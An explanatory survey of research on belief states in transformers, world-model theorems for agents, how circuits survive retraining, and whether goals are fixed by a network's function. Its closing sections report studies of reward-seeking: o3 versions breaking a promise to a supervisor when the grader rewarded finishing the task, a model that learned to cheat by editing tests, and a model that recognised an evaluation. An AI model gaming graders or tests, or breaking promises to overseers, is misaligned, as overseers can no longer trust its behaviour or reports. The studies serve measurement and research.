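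The training data contains only tokens, and many different hidden mechanisms could have produced it. The networks have in common a compact summary of what each history implies about the future, so "belief" here should refer to that summary. A distribution over hidden states is one way to write it down.

Although the untrained networks failed, they probably contain the information too, in a scrambled form, because a network with random weights usually has different activations for different inputs. Training arranges the information so that a linear formula can recover it. The hand-built transformer shows that no theorem requires this arrangement, so its appearance in four architectures is an experimental finding about what training tends to produce.

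### What attention changes

The Bayesian update is recursive, since each new belief starts from the previous one. A recurrent network can work in the same order, but attention processes all the earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined how a one-layer transformer deals with this constraint on Mess3-type sources. The layer applies attention and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP). After attention, the activations formed a fractal different from the expected belief geometry, which appeared after the MLP.

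Piotrowski and colleagues derived this intermediate fractal from a formula that treats each token separately:

intermediate belief = π + Σ (belief given only that token − π).

Here π is the belief before any tokens arrive, and the sum runs over all the tokens so far. Older tokens get smaller corrections because the source has had more time to change state. In one network, the theory predicted that attention to a token would shrink by 45% with each step back, almost regardless of what the token was, and the measured attention closely matched.

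Applying the formula to the two-state source above makes clear why a further stage is necessary:

| Tokens so far | Correct probability of A | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| aa | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| aaa | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| aaaa | 0.78 | 1.02 |

The correct probability levels off because a fourth *a* gives the observer almost no new information. The separate corrections don't account for this overlap, so they eventually exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. In the trained transformer, the MLP turns the intermediate pattern into the right one. The architecture therefore affects the steps even when the end result is the same as an LSTM's.

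### Selection theorems

A related question is whether agents, which choose actions and don't just predict, must represent their environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal representation of it. The good regulator theorem of 1970 seems to contradict him only because it is usually summarised as saying that whatever controls a system well must be a model of that system. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, the proof shows only that under strong assumptions the best controller always responds to a given state in the same way. A controller that takes the same action in every state would therefore count as a model.

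In *Selection Theorems*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2021), proposed a programme to find better selection theorems. These theorems describe what kind of agent a process such as evolution, training or market competition will favour across a broad class of environments. Known examples include the coherence theorems, which show that an agent that never accepts a combination of bets that is sure to lose must behave as if it maximised some expected utility. The coherence theorems are about behaviour, but the programme's larger ambition, according to the post *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, is to reach conclusions about internal structure. It aims to prove that a system that reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small set of outcomes very probably has an internal world model and a search process. The post describes this claim as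 unproved.

In a review of johnswentworth's proposal, DragonGod compared selection theorems to the proof that sorting n items by comparing them takes at least about n·log n comparisons. The proof holds for every such sorting program on every computer, and selection theorems should likewise hold when AI architectures and training methods change. DragonGod also doubted that "agent" is the right category, because a language model trained only to predict text doesn't obviously have goals.

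### The world-model theorem

The theorem of Richens and colleagues is among the strongest results of this type. It concerns an agent with at least two actions in an environment with a finite number of states. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and these probabilities never change. The agent can see the current state and can reach any state from any other.

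A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such lists. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest list. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action, based on the goal and everything that has happened so far. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

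They prove that anyone who can query such a policy can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and n is 51, the error is at most about 0.10. Increasing n to 5,001 lowers this bound to about 0.01. For a rare transition with P = 0.001, the bound at n = 51 is about 0.007, several times the probability, so the agent may have learned nothing about whether the transition can happen.

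In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose that pushing a sticky door opens it 30% of the time. The agent has to press a red or a blue button and then push the door ten times, returning to it after each attempt. Red wins if the door opens at most k times; otherwise blue wins. Blue is the better bet for k = 2, with a 62% chance of winning, and red is better for k = 3, with a 65% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches from blue to red at k = 3, and an experimenter who sees the switch can infer that the door opens about three times in ten. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which is why the error depends on δ. The experimenter only needs to see the agent's first move for each k.

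Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent need not contain any model if it is optimal only for goals it must achieve in the next step. Such an agent must select the action most likely to work, but it doesn't have to represent how likely that action is to work.

They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem gives.

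### Agents that randomise or can't see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between red and blue always has at least half the best possible chance of winning, and its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also proves a version for agents that can't see the state, but it relies on goals about the hidden states. An agent could achieve such a goal without being able to tell that it had. If the goals concern only what the agent can observe, it may not need to know the underlying world at all, as in the extreme case where every state looks the same.

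Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, deals with hidden states by asking what the agent must remember, and requires good performance only on average. Suppose a bet on some future observation wins 80% of the time after one history and 20% of the time after another. An agent whose memory is identical after both histories must bet the same way in each case. Always betting on the observation is ideal after the first history, but after the second it wins 20% of the time when betting against it would win 80%, a shortfall of 75% relative to the best possible. The average shortfall over the two histories is 37.5%, and randomising doesn't reduce it. An agent with a smaller average shortfall across such pairs must have a memory that differs between the two histories in many of them.

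This is the same reasoning that required a recurrent network to distinguish 01 from 10, extended to imperfect agents. It also shows that what an agent must represent depends on its task. An agent that faces only yes-or-no bets needs to know only which side is more likely, so its choices can't reveal whether a probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Recovering the number requires asking the agent to choose between the event and lotteries with various known odds. Nayebi proves that if two agents remember only what their bets require, and both bet almost perfectly, their memories distinguish the same histories. Either memory can then be translated into the other, though the two may encode those distinctions in entirely different ways.

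### Present, stored and used

The world-model theorem relies only on the agent's choices, so the full function determines whether an agent contains a world model in the theorem's sense. The theorem therefore applies to any architecture, but this also limits what "contain" can mean. Richens and colleagues say the theorem doesn't establish that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

An agent could look up its choice of button in a table. For the door, the table has blue for k = 0, 1 and 2, and red from 3 onwards. Anyone can read the door's probability from the point where the colour changes, but the agent never calculates it. One could reply that a table for every goal would be impossibly large, and Cifuentes shows that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A real network has to compress, and an efficient way is to store the transition probabilities and work out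 each choice from them. That makes a stored model plausible, but the argument relies on the network's limited size, which the theorem does not assume. Brooks's view also partly survives, since a policy can carry all the information in a model without explicitly representing the world.

Part of the confusion comes from the term "world model." *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply it to several kinds of system, including learned simulators and models that generate video. Richens and colleagues use the term to mean an estimate of how actions change the world. Other researchers use it for a representation of the world's current state, such as the positions of the pieces in a board game. A network could have such a representation without being able to predict what happens next.

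For belief states, a linear map from activations to beliefs is more specific evidence about the form of the representation than outputs can provide. The network may not use the information a probe finds, and Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether it updates its beliefs with this representation. Interchange interventions could test this by swapping in a different belief and checking whether later predictions change accordingly. In a transformer, the swap might have to cover earlier positions too, because later positions can still attend to the original tokens.

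### Beyond synthetic data

The sources in Shai and colleagues' experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, nobody can write down the hidden states or calculate the correct beliefs. A full belief would also need more numbers than the residual stream has, so a language model could hold only a compressed version, and the theory doesn't yet predict what the compression would leave out.

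Shai and colleagues do cite some indirect evidence from an earlier study of transformers trained on ordinary text. The study found that the activations at a single position carry information about several future tokens, and that information about distant tokens is easiest to read in the middle layers. One would expect this if the model keeps distinctions that its next prediction doesn't need. But it's also compatible with a much cruder summary than a belief state, such as one that records only the topic and the grammar of the current sentence.

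The evidence for agents is further from practical use. The method of Richens and colleagues requires an agent to return to exactly the same state dozens of times, which is easy in an environment with 20 states. Nayebi suggests that bets against known odds could recover the predictions of advanced agents in open-ended settings, since this method needs no assumption about how the environment changes. The bets would have to be about events that someone can check afterwards, such as whether a software agent's next edit will pass the tests. They would recover only the predictions they test, and the experimenter would also have to make sure that the agent was trying to win.

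## Which findings carry over to another architecture or training method

If findings about the function a network computes carry over better than findings about its circuits, networks with different architectures should learn nearly the same function from the same task, even if they use different parts to compute it. Researchers can test this by training different architectures on the same task. They can also keep the architecture and change the training, which is how most deployed models change between versions.

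### Four architectures against exact answers

The cross-entropy theorem doesn't depend on the architecture, so the ideal predictor is the same for a transformer as for an LSTM. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't establish whether a particular architecture can represent or learn that predictor. They therefore trained four kinds of network on tasks with known ideal predictions: a transformer, an LSTM, Mamba, and an MLP. Mamba is a state-space model. Like an LSTM, it carries a running summary of fixed size, and each new token determines how much of the old summary the model keeps. The MLP receives all the earlier tokens as one long list and has neither attention nor a running summary.

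Three of the tasks allow a comparison between architectures:

- Secret codes, the task described earlier, in which the network has to rule out partners that have already appeared.
- Hidden Markov models. Every sequence comes from a new source with five hidden states. The sequence opens with a description of the source, and the network then has to update the probability of each state as symbols arrive.
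- Associative recall. The network sees sixteen pairs of symbols, then the first half of one pair, and has to supply the second half.

For the first two tasks, Agarwal and colleagues compared the network's uncertainty, measured as entropy, with that of the exact answer. Comparing entropies misses some mistakes, because a 90:10 split has the same entropy as a 10:90 split. For the transformers, they also compared the full distributions, which agreed closely.

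| Architecture | Secret codes, error in bits | Hidden Markov models, error in bits | Recall, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

The LSTM did well on the codes, where it only had to remember which partners had appeared. With hidden Markov models it was no better than the MLP, and on recall it was guessing among 256 possible answers. It seems to have failed to learn how to store the pairs and look them up. Lack of space probably wasn't the cause, because sixteen pairs take at most 16 × 16 = 256 bits to store, and a summary of 128 numbers has room for that.

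The ideal function is the same for every architecture, but whether a network attains it depends on its architecture. If an LSTM replaced the transformer, the description "computes the posterior predictive" would still be right for the codes but badly wrong for recall.

Agarwal and colleagues' claim that LSTMs can't carry a belief forward while the hidden state changes is too general, because Riechers and colleagues found the expected belief-state geometry in LSTMs. Each of Riechers and colleagues' LSTMs learned a single source and could build its probabilities into the weights, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' LSTMs had to read new probabilities at the start of every sequence.

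The ranking of the transformer and Mamba is also uncertain. A transformer that Agarwal and colleagues tuned for the hidden Markov task had an error of 0.000075 bits, about 650 times smaller than that of the transformer in the table, which was almost the same size. Training settings affected the error on this task far more than the choice between a transformer and Mamba did.

Agarwal and colleagues trained the tuned transformer on sequences of 20 symbols. They also trained a version without attention in its last two layers, and its error at that length was still only 0.0016 bits. On sequences of 50 symbols, its error rose to 1.79 bits, compared with 0.029 for the full transformer. Anyone who tested only 20-symbol sequences would have concluded that both networks had learned the exact method.

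### Do transformers and Mamba learn the same features?

Mamba has no attention heads, and its units have no obvious counterparts in a transformer. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared the two architectures using sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The method works on activations from any architecture.

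Wang, Ge and colleagues made an early comparison of two small models trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. They recorded when each feature was active over a million tokens, then found the Mamba feature most strongly correlated with each Pythia feature. The average correlation was 0.74.

That number is hard to interpret without a baseline. The average correlation was 0.76 between Pythia and a second Pythia trained from a different random start, and 0.81 between two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia. So repeating the analysis lowers the average from a perfect 1 to 0.81, a new random start lowers it by another 0.05, and the new architecture by only another 0.02. The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those that respond to a single word, while more complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

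Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, report what looks like the opposite result. They compared Mamba-130M with GPT-2 Small and found that only 5% of features were transferable. Activation similarity was 0.78 but functional similarity was just 0.23, and they take this to mean that features that look alike often encode different information.

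The two studies can both be right, because a correlation only measures whether two features are active on the same tokens. Suppose a feature in each model responds to the word "bank". One might make financial words more likely to come next, while the other helps track the sentence's grammar. The two features would be perfectly correlated, but neither could replace the other.

Differences between the studies other than architecture could have lowered the 5% figure. GPT-2 Small and Mamba were trained on different text. Wang, Ge and colleagues used a dictionary of 24,576 features for each layer, whereas Mohan and colleagues first compressed the activations to 230 numbers. The 5% figure comes from a two-sentence comparison in an appendix, which gives no figure for two transformers trained from different random starts. If few features transfer even between those, the low figure is little evidence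 about Mamba. There is therefore fairly good evidence that features in the two architectures respond to similar things, but only weak evidence that those features have different functions.

### The same steps in different machinery

Induction, the two-step copying that transformers do with attention heads, is a better test of whether an algorithm carries over, because its steps are well understood. Mamba has to do it without attention heads. Wang, Ge and colleagues swapped activations along particular paths and traced the process mainly to layer 17. When the text contains A followed by B, an operation that mixes each token with the few before it combines A with B, and the layer writes the result into its running state. When A reappears, the model retrieves B from that state. For some reason, Mamba writes the information one position later than it needs to, when it reads the token after B.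 Mamba and transformers share the general method of storing a token with its predecessor and looking it up later, but they carry it out with different parts.

Unlike ordinary language models, diffusion language models start from text with many hidden tokens and fill these in over several rounds, using the words on both sides. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small transformers of both kinds that differed only in their training objective and in which positions each token could attend to. They tested the models on sequences of 256 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much the repetition raised the log-probability of the right token.

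With two layers, the ordinary transformers scored 3.46, which makes the right token about 32 times more likely. The diffusion models scored 4.39 (81 times) when they could see the neighbours on both sides of the hidden token, but only 2.23 (9 times) with only those on the left, so their advantage came from the extra context.

The diffusion models used an extended version of the familiar circuit. One head recorded the token to the left of each position, another recorded the token to the right, and four or five later heads used both records to find the match. To check this, Catruna and Radoi hid a token between X and Y in a text that also contained "X A Q" and "J B Y". The left neighbour, X, suggested A and the right neighbour, Y, suggested B, and the models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Removing the head that recorded left neighbours shifted the prediction towards B, and removing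 the one that recorded right neighbours shifted it towards A.

All six networks examined had this organisation, but the heads that carried it out were in different positions in each one. A list of heads from one network therefore no longer applied when the same design was retrained from a new random start. The description of the steps needed only one change to fit a new training objective, which was to add the right-hand neighbour.

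### Converting a trained model

Developers often make a diffusion language model by converting an autoregressive one. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two converted models with their originals: Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA with LLaMA-2-7B. For each task, the study kept the 1,000 edges with the largest estimated effect on the answer, using only examples that both models in a pair got right.

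The indirect-object task and "greater than", where the model has to supply a later year than the one in the prompt, depend mainly on earlier text. The other two tasks depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and in infilling it supplies a missing phrase. The table gives the approximate number of edges that each pair shared, calculated from the reported overlaps, and the average layer of the important components before and after conversion.

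| Task | Qwen to Dream: shared edges | Average layer | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA: shared edges | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater than | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves the old mechanism where it still suits the task and reorganises it elsewhere. In support of this, the average layer of the computation moved about ten layers earlier in both pairs for Countdown and infilling, and much less for the other tasks. The shared edges are weaker evidence, since Dream kept more of Qwen's edges for infilling than for the indirect-object task, and edge counts vary between repeated analyses of a single network. Some of the shared edges clearly matter, though, because removing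 them cut accuracy on the indirect-object task to 28.1%, while removing equally many of the other edges left it at 92.4%.

Conversion changes the objective, the attention pattern and the training data together, so the comparison can't show which of them moved the computation. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) describes separating the effects of the objective from those of the architecture and starting weights as a central challenge for this kind of work. Catruna and Radoi avoided most of the problem by training from scratch, but their models had at most three layers.

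### Circuits after further training

Fine-tuning keeps the architecture and starts from the existing weights, so circuits should survive it more easily than other changes. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning mostly added components to existing circuits, but they used tasks that the models could already do. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose arithmetic tasks that the models initially did poorly. The circuits' components mostly stayed the same, while the connections between them changed at two to three times the rate of the components. Some of this difference may come from the method used to find the circuits, because connections also vary more than components when researchers repeat an analysis.

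Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, studied training for mathematical reasoning. After distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's written reasoning, about two-thirds of the attention heads in the original circuits remained active, as did all the MLP layers. The MLP result is less impressive than it sounds, because they counted each layer as a single component. Distillation also added many new heads, while reinforcement learning with an algorithm called GRPO added only a few, which appeared and disappeared as the reward fluctuated.

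Their evidence that the new heads do the reasoning is weak. Switching off five to ten of them in a small distilled model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question mathematics exam, from 30% to 26.6%, a difference of one question. In a larger model, the same procedure raised the score from 40% to 53.3%.

Other studies suggest that reinforcement learning changes how strongly a model uses its existing pathways more than which pathways it has. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four pairs of models before and after this kind of training. On one set of maths problems, the average strength of the connections in DeepSeek-Math rose by 4% to 19%, depending on how much of each answer they analysed. On a second set, it fell slightly in three of four settings. A model trained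 on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, rather than on rewards for its own new attempts, showed weaker or inconsistent changes.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed the small model OLMo-2-1B through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on school maths problems. Its accuracy on the first try rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Probes for mistakes in reasoning were about equally accurate at every stage, so the training didn't seem to give the model a clearer representation of what a mistake is. But the model's accuracy rose by only about three percentage points, so the representation may have improved too little for the probes to detect.

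The clearest case of a circuit losing its role comes from ordinary pretraining. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* follows circuits in OLMo-2-1B through a run of about 4 trillion tokens. It gives the circuit for the indirect-object task a necessity score, which measures how much the model depends on the circuit. The score was 50% to 70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage, then dropped to between 9% and 13% in the final stage. That stage used better text and a falling learning rate, and lasted about 51 billion tokens, little more than 1% of the training. The architecture and the text-prediction objective stayed the same throughout.

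### When the prediction fails and the circuit survives

A change of objective can also make a computational-level prediction fail while much of the old circuit stays in use, which reverses the expected order. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) provides an example of such a prediction. The researchers asked language models the same question many times and grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The share of answers in the largest group is the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

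Nothing in next-token training mentions the meaning of an answer, but Nakkiran and colleagues explain why it should still produce calibration. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and a model gives its favourite 70% of the time although this answer is right in only 60% of such cases. Its average penalty is

−0.6 · ln 0.7 − 0.4 · ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696.

If the model lowered its confidence to 60%, the penalty would fall to 0.673. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment of this kind would reduce its penalty. They then assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn, which is plausible but only partly proved.

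A reward for correct answers has a different optimum. In the same example, a calibrated model gives the right answer with probability 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.52, while a model that always gives the likelier answer is right 60% of the time. The model that maximizes this reward is therefore completely confident in its answers, even though 40% of them are wrong.

The penalty for moving away from the original model limits this but doesn't prevent it. If the original model is calibrated and β is 0.1, confidence in the likelier answer still rises from 60% to about 92% under the formula given earlier for the ideal model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) also derives this formula.

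The experiments fit this account. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Only models with no training beyond pretraining were reliably calibrated, and only when they answered in a word or a sentence. With the same weights, these models lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step. The theory also explains this, because a model can adjust its confidence only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it will reach.

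Reinforcement learning can invalidate a prediction about what a model computes, although Park and colleagues found that it added only a few heads to a model's circuits. These results come from different models, so it is plausible, but not yet shown, that both effects occur in the same model. Measuring calibration and circuits in one model before and after training would test this directly.

### What each kind of finding depends on

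Findings about the ideal function carry over when only the architecture changes. How well a finding about a trained network carries over depends on whether the change affects something the finding assumes.

| Kind of finding | What it assumes | What breaks it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ideal function for an objective | The same objective and the same distribution of data | A new objective, such as a reward for correct answers | Nakkiran and colleagues on calibration |
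| A network attains the ideal function | An architecture that can learn it, and inputs like those in training | A less suitable architecture, or longer inputs | Agarwal and colleagues on recall and on sequences of 50 symbols |
| The steps of an algorithm | A task that still suits those steps, and access to the same context | A task that needs planning, or context on both sides | Catruna and Radoi on induction; Kong and colleagues on Countdown |
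| Features that respond to the same things | Similar training data | Possibly different data, or a stricter test of what the features do | Wang, Ge and colleagues; Mohan and colleagues |
| The components and connections in a circuit | The same weights, or weights close to them | A new random start, and sometimes a short period of further training | Catruna and Radoi; Wang, Hu and colleagues; *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* |

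## Whether a network's goals are settled by the function it computes

When a company replaces one network with another, it may want to know whether the new one has the same goals. If the full function a network computes determines its goals, then comparing outputs is the right test, even though nobody can compare them all. But if goals depend on how a network produces its outputs, two networks could give the same output for every input and still have different goals.

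The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program will usually predict its moves better by assuming it wants to win than by tracing the currents in its chips. On Dennett's view, we don't have to find anything hidden inside the program to confirm that it really wants to win.

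### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. In their main example, a mouse stands between two squares, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees the cheese and then moves one way or the other. To score how strongly it pursues the cheese, a researcher takes three steps:

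1. Choose a utility function U, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Write down how agents of varying competence would behave if they pursued U. The probability of action a in situation s is
   π_β(a | s) = e^(β·U(a, s)) / Σ e^(β·U(a′, s)),
   where U(a, s) is the utility to expect from the action and the sum runs over all available actions. An agent with β = 0 acts at random, and one with a very large β almost always picks the best action.
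3. Find the β that best predicts the real agent's policy π, and compare its predictions with random guessing among the n available actions:
   MEG(π) = max over β of the average of [log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)].

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. If the agent makes several decisions, their scores add up. Scores are in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time. The best-fitting β is about 1.10, which also gives the cheese side a probability of 0.9. The score is then

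0.9 · log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 + 1 ≈ −0.47 + 1 = 0.53 bits.

| Mouse | How often it gets the cheese | Score for pursuing cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 100% | 1 bit |
| Usually goes to the cheese | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Moves at random | 50% | 0 |
| Always turns left | 50% | 0 |
| Usually avoids the cheese | 10% | 0.53 bits |

The mouse that usually avoids the cheese scores as highly as the one that usually finds it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such agents a negative score instead. The mouse that always turns left scores zero for pursuing cheese but would score a full bit for pursuing the left-hand square. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Measuring how strongly a language model pursues the text it writes would therefore be uninformative, so researchers have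 to choose some effect of the text as the goal.

Researchers can also search over many utility functions and keep the one that best predicts a policy's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid with a cliff and a goal region of one to four squares. As the goal region grew, the best policies for reaching it scored lower on goal-directedness, since reaching a larger region is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But when the search could choose the utility function, the score stayed high. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behavior better than the one the experimenters had used to create them.

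Two networks with the same full function always get the same score in the same environment, even if their internals differ. That score can change if the environment changes.

### One policy, three readings

The equal scores for seeking and avoiding cheese are an instance of a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how an AI system might infer people's preferences from their behavior. They describe an agent as a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. A pair (p, R) fits the agent's behavior if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the agent follows.

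Many readings fit any given policy. For the mouse that always goes to the cheese, three of them are:

| Reading | What the mouse wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | To get the cheese (R) | It takes the best action |
| Perverse | To avoid the cheese (−R) | It takes the worst action |
| Habitual | Nothing | It goes to the cheese side whatever the reward |

All three predict the same move in every possible situation, so no further test could separate them, and someone who knew the mouse's full function would still have to choose among them.

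Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by picking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show why this fails here when the complexity of a reading is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running a reading's planner on its reward gives the policy, so no reading that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The habitual reading consists of the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward, so it is about as simple as a reading can be. The perverse reading only adds two minus signs to the rational one, so its program is almost the same length.

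For people, the reading we would call correct is probably longer than the habitual one, because it has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, and the policy doesn't show which is which. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and seemed to do so more for chocolate than for wine. A full reading would have to state how much of each price was preference and how much was error. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that separating the two takes extra information is informal, unlike their results about the other readings. They also considered complexity measures that count running time, and the habitual reading does just as well on those.

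Choosing a reading requires normative assumptions, which concern what an agent could plausibly want or how it could reasonably pursue it. One such assumption is that an agent chooses an action more often the better it serves its goals. In the formula for MEG, this means allowing only positive values of β, which rules out the perverse mouse. This assumption can mislead us when an agent makes the same mistake repeatedly. If a mouse always turns left because it can't smell anything on its right, we would wrongly conclude that it prefers the left.

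McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, let the agent's beliefs vary as well as its goals. They prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some combination of goal and beliefs about the environment. The proof uses an agent that believes a single wrong move would make success impossible. A pocket calculator could thus count as an agent that believes it can't succeed if it gives any answer to 48 + 27 except 75. This description doesn't help predict the calculator's answers, because stating the belief requires already knowing all of them. McGregor and colleagues accept that such interpretations will rarely be useful, and say that their framework can't yet pick out the better ones.

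These results limit what the full function can settle about a network's goals, but they matter for prediction only if the network is changed. The rational, perverse and habitual mice will always behave alike if nobody changes them, but they would behave differently from one another if someone improved their planning. A perverse mouse that became rational would start to avoid the cheese, while the habitual mouse has no goal that better planning could serve.

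### Goals that agree only in training

A more practical uncertainty arises when two goals lead to the same actions in training but different ones elsewhere. If the network pursues the goal its designers didn't intend, this is called goal misgeneralisation.

In the standard example, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The network learned to run to the right rather than look for the coin. Both policies produce the same behavior in training, but if someone moves the coin, a network that runs to the right may pass it by, while one that seeks coins will go after it.

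Here the full function distinguishes the two goals, although behaviour on the training levels does not. But an agent that loves coins and a perverse one that hates them would behave the same wherever the coin was placed.

Moving a coin is easy, but finding a case that shows whether a language model wants to serve its developers or please its grader is much harder. If the grader rewards what the developers want, models with either goal will behave identically. A tester could write in the prompt that the grader wants something else, but a capable model may not believe this or may recognise a test. When researchers set the grader's wishes against the user's in this way, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code in the user's preferred style.

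Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, avoid the prompt and change what the model believes. This is the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI in which later versions of o3 sided more with their grader. They make two copies of a model and train both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards a feature f and developers who prefer its opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

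grader gap = (how often the first copy's output has f) − (how often the second copy's output has f).

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader and negative for one that follows the developers. The documents have to describe both parties because, in early trials where they described only one, models inferred that the other would want the same thing.

The simplest features in the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, were coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during o3's reinforcement learning. Gaps between other parties, such as users and an invented EU law, changed comparatively little.

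Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then couldn't finish its task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it if the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

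In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The late version would look honest in any test where it believed honesty earned reward. These versions came from a training run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. But on the other three tests, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the original model's preference for the grader, which that copy's training had to overcome. They also checked the method on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where it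 learned to cheat by editing the tests. Its average gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

Training on the documents changes the network's weights, so this method does more than sample more of the original network's full function. Two networks with identical outputs but different weights could change differently when trained on the same documents, and so have different gaps. The result is evidence about the original model only if training changed its beliefs and little else. Højmark and colleagues found some evidence for this in their checks, but they did not compare the models broadly before and after training.

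### The lookup table

The opposing view is that having a goal depends on internal organisation. The best-known argument for a view of this kind is about intelligence. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could converse for an hour as sensibly as any person. Its programmers had stored every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and gives the next line. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own. If he is right, intelligence depends on how a system produces its outputs.

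The argument also applies to goals. A network might solve mazes by representing the exit and searching for a path to it. A lookup table could list the move the network makes at every position in every maze up to a certain size. The two would compute the same function on those mazes and have the same MEG score, but only the network would contain anything that could be called a goal.

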